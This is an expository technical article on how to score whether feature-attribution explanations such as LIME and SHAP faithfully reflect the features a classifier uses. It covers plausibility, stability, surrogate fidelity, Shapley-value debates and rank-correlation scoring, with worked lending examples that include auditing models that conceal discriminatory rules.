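# Fidelity metrics: scoring whether an explanation reflects the features a classifier uses

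## What a fidelity score is meant to judge

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as e-mails into spam or not spam, or loan applicants into accept or refuse. It takes in variables about the case, called features, and returns a class, often by way of a score such as a probability. Developers usually build a classifier by fitting it to past cases, and the result can combine its features in so many ways that nobody can tell from inspecting it why an applicant was refused. Sometimes the owner also keeps the workings secret. A common remedy is feature attribution, in which a method called an explainer gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the output as a vector that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the inputs. Sorting the features by the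 size of these attributions gives a ranking.

The ranking may be wrong about the classifier. An explanation has fidelity, or is faithful, when it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). In some settings the law requires this. A lender in the United States who refuses credit must state the principal reasons, and under the official reading of the rule, those reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" (discussed at length in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Checking fidelity also matters in practice because explainers contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was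 below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation.

### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method needs nothing from the classifier except answers to queries. Starting from the one input to explain, it makes several thousand perturbations, altered copies in which some features keep their values and others lose them, and it records the classifier's answer to each. Every copy $z$ gets a weight $\pi(z)$ that shrinks with its distance from the original. LIME then looks for the linear formula $g$ that minimises

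$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's answer and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which features the copy kept. A cap on the number of features in $g$ keeps the formula short enough to read. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. The idea is that a curved decision boundary looks roughly straight from close up, so a linear formula can serve near one input even when none would serve everywhere. The copies are random, and for that reason two runs on the same input can give different coefficients, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out.

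SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed from cooperative game theory. There the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the classifier's output. Take a coalition $S$, meaning a set of features whose values the explainer holds fixed, and let $v(S)$ be the average output when the remaining features vary. Adding feature $i$ to the coalition changes this average by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, its marginal contribution. The size of the change depends on what $S$ already contains, so SHAP averages over every coalition without $i$:

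$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

with $F$ the set of all features. The weights have a simple meaning. Add the features one at a time in every possible order, note the jump when $i$ arrives, and take the mean of the jumps. The attributions of all the features then add up to the gap between the output for this input and the average output. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, so software normally works from a sample of them. One popular version, Kernel SHAP, obtains the values by a weighted linear regression on perturbed inputs, which makes it a close relative of LIME with different weights.

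### A classifier that decides on one feature

Suppose a lender screens applicants with a classifier that takes ten features: gender, income, savings, years in the current job, size of the loan, length of the loan, home ownership, other debts, late payments and postcode. The classifier refuses every woman and accepts every man, regardless of the other nine features. Gender is a protected feature here, meaning that the lender may not lawfully base decisions on it. An auditor wants to find out what the decisions depend on but cannot inspect the classifier, and sees only an explainer's ranking of the features. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, built classifiers of this kind for their experiments. One predicted reoffending from whether the defendant was African-American, and another sorted good borrowers from bad by gender.

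For example, a classifier might output 1 (refusal) for every woman and 0 for every man, with women making up 40% of applicants. When SHAP explains a woman's refusal, the average output is 1 if gender is held fixed and 0.4 if it is not, whichever other features are held fixed. SHAP therefore gives gender 0.6 and every other feature zero, which is the correct ranking. LIME also ranks the features correctly, because changing gender flips the output and changing any other feature has no effect.

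That calculation varies the free features independently of the fixed ones. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ to account for the correlations in the data, and treat independence as a convenient approximation. Suppose 70% of low-income applicants are women, and set the other eight features aside. Under that definition, fixing income alone for a low-income woman raises the expected output from 0.4 to 0.7. SHAP then divides the 0.6 into 0.45 for gender and 0.15 for income, although the rule does not use income. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between explainers to choices like this and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

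If the lender has installed a concealing model, which answers an explainer's queries differently from ordinary inputs, the auditor may see income at the top of the ranking and gender at the bottom. That ranking should get a low fidelity score, but it may not score low on several other measures used for explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the evaluation measures in 362 publications into 41 groups, and they keep fidelity separate from plausibility and from stability (which they call continuity).

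### Plausibility

An auditor who reads that income, savings and late payments drove a refusal will probably find nothing odd, since a careful loan officer would give the same reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people. The income-first ranking is plausible but false, and this combination worries them most. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

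Checking whether people work better with the explanations doesn't measure fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explainer highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the content-word explanations because they look more sensible, so they follow the classifier more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it made its predictions.

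Faithful explanations can also look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The explanation was useful because it faithfully reflected the classifier's flawed rule. But a viewer who didn't know how the classifier had been trained could have blamed LIME instead. An odd explanation can come from a flawed model or a flawed explainer, and Dembinsky and colleagues note that people cannot reliably tell which.

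A high fidelity score therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is good either. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) measured fidelity on image classifiers with progressively randomised weights and found that the scores hardly changed as the classifiers got worse.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of fidelity, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This still allows experiments like the one with the lender's classifier, where the decision rule is known to the person who wrote it, because comparing a ranking with a known rule does not require an opinion about what the classifier should have used.

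### Stability

An explanation is stable if a small change in the input leaves it nearly unchanged. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by searching the neighbourhood of an input $x$ for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert},$$

where $e(x)$ is the vector of attributions for $x$ and $x'$ is a neighbour. Low values mean high stability. In their tests LIME and SHAP were steady on a linear classifier and varied a good deal between neighbouring inputs on a neural network.

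An explainer that returns the same attributions for every applicant, with income first and gender last, gets a perfect score of zero on this measure, even though it is wrong every time on the lender's classifier. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that naively minimising sensitivity leads to this kind of constant explanation.

A faithful explanation can also be unstable. Imagine a different classifier, which judges applicants under 25 by their savings and everyone else by their late payments. If it refuses two nearly identical applicants, one a week short of 25 and the other a week past it, a correct explanation names savings for the first and late payments for the second. Cases like this weaken researchers' common argument that instability proves an explanation unfaithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that argument assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs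 if and only if its reasoning is similar. Here the inputs and decisions are similar, but the reasoning is not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether explanations should be stable when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging the model wants its quirks included, whereas someone studying the phenomenon behind the data wants the explanation to be at least as stable as the model.

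Experimental evidence supports measuring an explainer's stability and accuracy separately, because neither reliably indicates the other. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, trained logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 datasets. The formulas of these classifiers give each feature's true contribution, so an explainer's ranking of the features can be checked against the true one. On logistic regression, LIME was far less stable than SHAP, with an average ratio of 2.17 against 0.172, where lower is more stable. But LIME's rankings were closer to the truth, with an average rank correlation of 0.497 against 0.396. (The ratio grows with the size of the attributions, so some of the gap in stability may only reflect scale.) A third method, which replaces one feature's value with values from other cases and records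 the average change in output, was fairly stable, with a ratio of 0.191, and also the most accurate, with a correlation of 0.55.

### Surrogate fidelity

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates the classifier. In much of the literature, "fidelity" is the share of cases in which the two give the same output, and this is the meaning most easily confused with the one used here. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, explains why agreement on outputs is weak evidence about which features the classifier uses. Most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate with the rule "predict arrest if the person is black" could match the model's predictions fairly well while misdescribing how it makes them.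 Rudin uses this argument to criticise the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Because COMPAS is secret, the argument shows that ProPublica's inference was unsafe, but not that COMPAS ignores race.

In the lender's case, the same gap could hide a classifier that accepts every man and refuses every woman. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 files, the applicant is either a woman with under three years in her current job or a man with more. A stand-in that refuses applicants with short job tenure would agree with the classifier 95% of the time without using gender. A stand-in that accepts every woman and refuses every man would use the right feature but never agree with the classifier.

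Ribeiro and colleagues use both ideas in one paper. LIME minimises an error that measures how badly the linear formula imitates the classifier near one input, and they call a close match "local fidelity". In a separate experiment they trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction and measured what share of those features the explanations recovered. LIME recovered over 90%. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (2022) calls the two quantities "predictive fidelity" and "explanatory fidelity". On an artificial chess dataset, its stand-in models scored 1.0 for predictive fidelity and 0.9 for explanatory fidelity. On its real datasets it reports only the predictive score, because the explanatory one needs a known correct explanation. Surrogate fidelity is probably popular in large part because anyone who can query a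 classifier can compute it.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, defend a version of the output test. They argue that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They therefore turn attributions into a predictor and measure how much of the variation in the model's output it reproduces on unseen data. This is a reasonable necessary condition, at least for models in which the features' effects add up. It is not sufficient when features correlate, because an explanation that credits job tenure would also rebuild most of the lender's decisions.

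### The two compared objects

One row of results in Carmichael and Scheirer's paper has four numbers under the heading "fidelity". The row is for a concealing model that bases its decisions on race in the COMPAS data, with LIME as the explainer.

| What the score compares | With what | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's decisions on ordinary inputs | The decisions of the race-based rule | 0.99 |
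| The classifier's sorting of inputs into ordinary ones and explainer's queries | Their true origin | 0.99 |
| LIME's ranking of the features | The features that the race-based rule uses | 0.23 |
| The auditor's estimate of how normal each answer is | Whether the classifier treated that input as ordinary | 0.81 |

Someone who heard only that "fidelity was 0.99" might take the explanation for nearly perfect. The explanation scored 0.23.

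Carmichael and Scheirer define each quantity with care, but confusion starts when a score is quoted without its definition. Other papers add further definitions. In *φ-Table* (2025), fidelity is the share of the variation in a model's output that a linear formula in a chosen set of features captures. Writers who agree that an explanation should match the model's behaviour must still decide which behaviour it should match and on which inputs. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

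The lender's auditor needs to compare the explainer's ranking with the features the classifier uses to decide. In the example, we stipulate that gender is the only such feature. For a real classifier, someone must first define what counts as using a feature.

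## What it means for a classifier to use a feature

Any sensible definition of "using a feature" identifies gender as the feature the lender's classifier uses, but for most classifiers, different sensible definitions give different answers. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators have to justify choices like which definition to use by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

### Five definitions

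Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output on the input $x$, and let $(a, x_{-i})$ be a copy of $x$ in which feature $i$ has the value $a$ and all other features keep their values. Feature $i$ could count as used in any of five senses:

1. *Presence in the rule*: the formula or program that computes $f$ contains $x_i$.
2. *Dependence anywhere*: for some input $x$ and some value $a$, $f(a, x_{-i}) \neq f(x)$.
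3. *Dependence in practice*: the same holds for a pair $x$ and $(a, x_{-i})$ that both occur in ordinary use.
4. *Decisiveness*: for the one input $x$ under explanation, some value $a$ gives $f(a, x_{-i}) \neq f(x)$.
5. *Predictiveness*: on ordinary inputs $X$, knowing feature $i$ helps to predict the output, either alone or on top of some set $S$ of other features. In symbols, $E[f(X) \mid X_S, X_i] \neq E[f(X) \mid X_S]$ for some $S$, which may be empty.

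Whether a feature appears in a rule depends on how the rule is worded. "Refuse women with savings and women without savings" mentions savings, but it refuses the same people as "refuse women". LIME and SHAP use only the classifier's outputs, so they cannot distinguish the two rules, and a test that required savings to appear in their rankings would wrongly penalise them.

The Dummy axiom treats a classifier as using a feature if its output depends on that feature for at least some inputs. It requires an explainer to give a score of zero to any feature that never changes the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss the axiom at length in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, instead hold that a good explanation identifies the features that best predict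 the model's output, and they base their score, AXE, on this idea.

### Hard cases

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has late payments or large debts, and an applicant has both. The lender would still refuse the applicant if only one of these problems were removed. So if a feature counts as a reason only when changing it alone would change the decision, this refusal has no reasons.

Exclusive or, written A xor B, is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Changing either feature always flips the output, so the output depends on both features for every input. But if the four combinations of values are equally common, the probability of a true output is still one half when only A is known. A helps predict the output only when B is also known, and the same holds for B, so a test of how well each feature predicts the output on its own would miss both.

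Suppose a table holds income in two identical columns and the classifier reads only the first. Changing only that column gives an applicant two different incomes, which no real applicant has. The classifier therefore does not depend in practice even on the column it reads. The unread column predicts the output just as well as the first.

A lender might also take gender out of the rule and instead refuse everyone with under three years in their current job. Because such short tenure is more common among women, gender still helps to predict the decision, even though changing an applicant's gender never changes it. Someone worried about discrimination may well want to know this, but it depends on the applicants as much as on the classifier.

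Finally, a concealing model might decide by gender on ordinary applications and by income on anything that looks like an explainer's query. Suppose income carries no information about gender. The rule contains income, and the output depends on it for some inputs, but no two real applicants get different decisions because their incomes differ. The same is true of any feature that the model reads only to distinguish queries from applications.

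| Case | Feature | In the rule | Anywhere | In practice | This decision | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, both present | A (likewise B) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A xor B | A (likewise B) | yes | yes | yes | yes | only with the other |
| Identical columns | the column read | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| | the unread copy | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Proxy | years in job | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
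| | gender | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Concealing model | gender | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| | income | yes | yes | no | only if the change makes the input look like a query | no |

Dependence in practice best suits an auditor who asks whether real applicants get different decisions because of their gender. Of the definitions about changing a feature, it is the only one that clearly excludes income as a feature the concealing model uses. It fails on identical columns, but treating the two columns as one feature solves this. Near-duplicates are harder, because the result then depends on the few applicants whose columns differ. If a refused applicant asks what to change, decisiveness comes closer to answering the question.

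### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP involves a similar choice. The free features can vary independently of the fixed ones or follow the correlations in the data, and in the lender's example this decided whether income got any credit. The two versions of $v(S)$ are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of free features. Researchers call the first interventional (or marginal) and the second conditional (or observational). Sarpong and Commey point out that they agree only when the features are independent. Interventional values obey the Dummy axiom. Conditional values can give credit to any feature that predicts the output, including one that the classifier never reads.

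In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend the interventional version using an example with two identical columns. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where the columns are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and take the input $(1,1)$. The average output is ½. Under conditional averaging, fixing either column reveals the other, so the first column fixed raises $v$ from ½ to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each column gets ¼. Under interventional averaging, fixing $x_2$ leaves the average at ½, so $x_1$ gets ½ and $x_2$ gets zero.

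Janzing and colleagues prefer the second answer because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the world outside. Learning that an applicant has a low income may make it more likely that she is a woman, but typing a low income into the program does not change the gender field. The group therefore considers Lundberg and Lee's target, the conditional average, wrong and the approximation to it correct, and warns against "improving" SHAP by estimating the target more accurately. The Shapley value guarantees that a player who adds nothing to $v$ gets nothing, but this does not prevent the error, because under conditional averaging the unread column does add something to $v$.

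The objection to interventional values is that they depend on impossible inputs. To compute them in this example, SHAP has to run the classifier on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. Rawal and colleagues hold that the classifier's behaviour on such inputs should not affect how anyone evaluates an explanation, and a concealing model exploits the dependence on them.

Chen and colleagues think neither interventional nor conditional values are right in general. They first show the difference on health data from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but did not use body mass index. Interventional values assigned zero credit to body mass index, while conditional values assigned it some credit and gave less to the other features.

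They then describe one use for each version. For a refused loan applicant, they want attributions that are "true to the model". They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features in both ways, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, but this was close to guaranteed. In a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how far the model's score falls when that feature is set to its mean.

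For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues want attributions that are "true to the data". Using gene measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. Recovering these genes is a different task from fidelity, because a gene the Lasso dropped has no effect on its output, however much that gene affects the simulated response. Chen and colleagues also got a similar result faster by fitting a model that spreads weight over correlated genes and then using interventional values. Fitting that model took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional values.

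A fidelity score concerns the model, so interventional values suit it better than conditional ones, though their use of impossible inputs is a concern. An explanation that credits body mass index misdescribes a model that does not take it as an input. Conditional values can still warn of proxies, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can find those too.

Other proposals are meant to keep both kinds of information. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. If gender influences job tenure, and the lender bases its decision on tenure but not gender, gender would have only an indirect effect. The method requires knowing which features influence which others, and an auditor may not know this. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley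 Value* (2023) splits the value into parts to unite the two versions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) count the need for additions such as causal reasoning against Shapley values, and doubt that these values suit people's reasons for wanting explanations. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still described the choice between the versions as an ongoing debate.

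### Irrelevant features with the largest Shapley values

When features are independent, the dispute over averaging disappears, but Shapley values can still conflict with a logical account of the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the output, whatever the values of the others. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. For the applicant with late payments and large debts, each of the two guarantees refusal by itself, so both are relevant although neither is decisive. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features that, changed together, would flip the decision, so relevance extends decisiveness from single features to groups.

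Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give this function of four yes-or-no features:

$$f = \bigl[(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \neg x_3) \vee (x_1 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge x_3) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3)\bigr] \wedge x_4.$$

Suppose the first three features record whether an applicant has sent in each of three documents, $x_4$ records whether the application came online, and an output of 1 means that the lender sends a reminder. The lender reminds online applicants who have exactly one document missing. An online applicant with complete documents, the input $(1,1,1,1)$, gets no reminder. The three documents alone guarantee this, because nobody with complete documents gets a reminder, whether they applied online or not. If any one document were missing, the lender would send a reminder. The three documents are therefore relevant for this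 input, and $x_4$ is irrelevant.

For the Shapley values, let all 16 inputs be equally likely. The average output depends on how many documents SHAP holds fixed and on whether it also fixes the channel:

| Documents held fixed | Average, channel free | Average, channel fixed | Contribution of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
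| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the features in random order, zero, one, two or three documents are equally likely to be present when we add the channel. The channel's Shapley value is therefore the mean of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four attributions must add up to −3/16, the output minus its average. The three documents share the remainder equally, at about −0.12 each, so the irrelevant channel has the largest attribution by absolute size.

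*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found problems of this kind by searching small functions exhaustively, so they might have occurred only in small functions. Huang and Marques-Silva later proved that an irrelevant feature can rank first with any number of features from four up.

How often this happens is less clear. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 62% of the functions and ranked first in 1.9%. They conclude that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed". But the first problem occurred in only about 10% of the roughly one million pairs of function and input, and the second in 0.16%. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, unlike a classifier fitted to data.

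Defenders of SHAP can reply that the signs matter. Applying online doubles the chance of a reminder when nothing else is fixed, so 0.17 correctly describes a push towards a reminder, which the complete documents outweighed. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply because the channel plays no part in producing or changing this outcome. They also found that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one of the same sign in about 1.1% of the pairs, so differences in sign can explain many of the reversals but not all.

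The two sides are applying different definitions. In practice, the lender's output depends on the channel, and the channel helps predict it. The error is to read the top feature in a SHAP ranking as the reason for a particular decision. A fidelity score that uses relevance as its reference would penalize SHAP here even if the software computed every value exactly.

Some of the critics' other examples have a simpler fix. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) includes a family of classifiers with two features and numbered classes. One outputs class 3 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs class 4 if $x_2 = 1$ and class 0 otherwise. For the input $(1,1)$, only $x_1$ determines whether the class is 3, yet its Shapley value is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 0.5. This happens because the calculation averages class numbers as if they were quantities. If $v$ instead averages a variable that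 is 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, the Shapley values become 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. *Explainability is Not a Game*, a later version of the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, has a classifier that predicts a student's number of extracurricular activities, so averaging makes sense there and the fix doesn't apply. It also doesn't help with the reminders, which have only two classes.

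Later work keeps the Shapley value but changes the function that assigns a value to each set of features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the negative results do not rule out Shapley values and proposes a new definition of the scores. According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, a new definition avoids all the known bad cases, and changing the existing software to use it barely slows it down. In the reminders example, we can let $v(S)$ be 1 if $S$ is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. Each document then gets ⅓ and the channel gets zero. The lecture *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes the flaws and then devotes two parts to correcting them.

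Sufficiency also has a weakness as a standard for auditors. It requires the output to stay the same for every possible value of the other features. If a model conceals which features it uses, its outputs on an auditor's queries therefore count as much as its decisions on real applicants.

### What attributions can reveal about local behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about a local form of decisiveness, which is how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its value in the input $x$. A refused applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a developer may want to know whether the output responds to a feature at all.

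The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the output for $x$ minus the average output over a baseline, a chosen distribution of comparison inputs. It is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to $x$.

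The feature must also be continuous near $x$, and the baseline must put some weight on values more than $\delta$ away. The class of possible models must include models that combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Under these conditions, any local behaviour is compatible with any attribution. Suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, and $x = 0$. Let the output be zero when the feature is within 0.2 of $x$, and $c$ times the distance beyond 0.2 otherwise. Small changes to the feature then have no effect. By completeness, the attribution must equal the output at $x$ minus the average output, which is $0 - 0.32c$. Choosing $c = -3.125$ gives an attribution of 1, and $c = 3.125$ gives −1. Outputs far from $x$ determine the attribution,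 although the question was about the model's behaviour near $x$.

It follows that nobody can use such attributions to tell two local behaviours apart reliably. Suppose that someone wants to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. Then

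$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1,$$

and a coin flip already achieves a sum of 1. The result undermines a common way of reading SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival.

The theorem covers only the worst case for methods that are complete and linear, so we cannot infer from it alone how SHAP performs on the networks people train in practice. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is broader than what the theorem shows. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, and found the true local behaviour by moving one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close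 to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at $x$ did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but every method was near chance on the three image data sets.

The theorem leaves several things possible. For a linear model, all of these methods recover the behaviour exactly. For sufficiently small changes, the slope at $x$ reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature. For larger changes, one can query the model repeatedly near $x$. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit change in the feature, then $n$ random queries detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability at least

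$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never report an effect where there is none. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a probability of 92% for a single feature. For ten features that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. The queries reveal how the model behaves at the points tested, and with a concealing model those may be points at which it behaves differently from how it treats real applicants.

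## Rank correlation between used features and ranked features

If evaluators have defined "using a feature" and know a test classifier's rule, they can list the features it uses and score an explanation by how well its feature ranking matches that list. A rank correlation expresses the match as a number between -1 and 1. That number also depends on the total number of features, how many the classifier uses, and how the software handles ties, so a perfect explanation can score well below 1.

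### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation coefficient, the ordinary one, applied to ranks instead of values. If two orderings give feature $i$ the ranks $a_i$ and $b_i$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. A pair of features is concordant if both orderings put the same one ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ features,

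$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, used both tau and rho to compare two rankings of six explanation methods. One ranking was based on how well the methods recovered the features an income classifier was known to use, and the other on a test that was easier to run. The rankings agreed on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs of methods and disagreed on 4, so tau was 7/15, or 0.47. Rho was 0.66. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't apply to the other.

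Many textbooks, and Ge and colleagues, give a shortcut for rho that needs only the differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In their example the squared differences add up to 12, and the shortcut correctly gives 0.66. The shortcut assumes that each ordering uses every rank from 1 to $n$ exactly once, which fixes the spread of the ranks in advance. Ties reduce that spread. The usual remedy is to give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy and then use the full formula, as Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) do in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*.

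A list of used and unused features consists almost entirely of ties. In the lender's example, with 10 as the highest rank, gender gets 10 and the other nine features get 5 each. If an explanation puts gender first and ranks the rest without ties, the squared differences add up to 60, and the shortcut formula gives 0.64, whereas the full formula gives 0.52. If the explanation puts gender last, the shortcut gives 0.09 instead of -0.52. The shortcut can't go below zero here, and it would give a random explanation 0.36 on average.

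Tau has a similar problem. Only the nine pairs that include gender can be concordant or discordant, but the denominator counts all 45, so the best possible value is 0.2. A common correction, tau-b, divides instead by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two orderings, but this raises the best value only to 0.45.

### The score for used features

Carmichael and Scheirer score an explainer by correlating its rankings with the used/unused split. For $F$ features and $N$ explained inputs, the score is

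$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(u, r_i), \qquad u_j = \begin{cases} F-1 & \text{if the classifier uses feature } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ lists the positions, from 0 to $F-1$, that the explainer gives the features for input $i$. For the lender's classifier, $u$ is 9 for gender and 0 for everything else. Any other pair of numbers would do as well, provided the used features get the larger one, because a correlation ignores the scale and the starting point. They do matter in the shortcut formula, though. Someone who treated 9 and 0 as finished ranks and put them into the shortcut would give a perfect explanation -0.24.

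The definition leaves three things unclear, and anyone who wants to reproduce the score has to settle them.

Carmichael and Scheirer sort the features by decreasing contribution and let $r$ be a feature's position in the sorted list. Under this definition, the top feature has position 0, but the used features have the largest value in $u$, so a perfect explanation of the lender's classifier would score -0.52. They also say that the score rises when used features rank higher, so the positions must run the other way here. The decreasing order is correct elsewhere in the paper, because a concealing model's owner wants few sensitive features to come before harmless ones, and the formula for that goal counts sensitive features with smaller positions.

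The paper also orders features by "contribution magnitude to the negative (adverse) outcome", which could mean signed or absolute contributions. In the lender's example, SHAP gives gender +0.6 for a refused woman and -0.4 for an accepted man. Gender comes first for both when sorted by absolute value, but last for the men when sorted by signed contribution to refusal. If 40% of applicants are women and the other nine features have tiny, distinct attributions, signed sorting gives this accurate explainer an average score of $0.4 \times 0.52 - 0.6 \times 0.52$, or about -0.10. Absolute values are suitable for testing whether the classifier uses gender at all.

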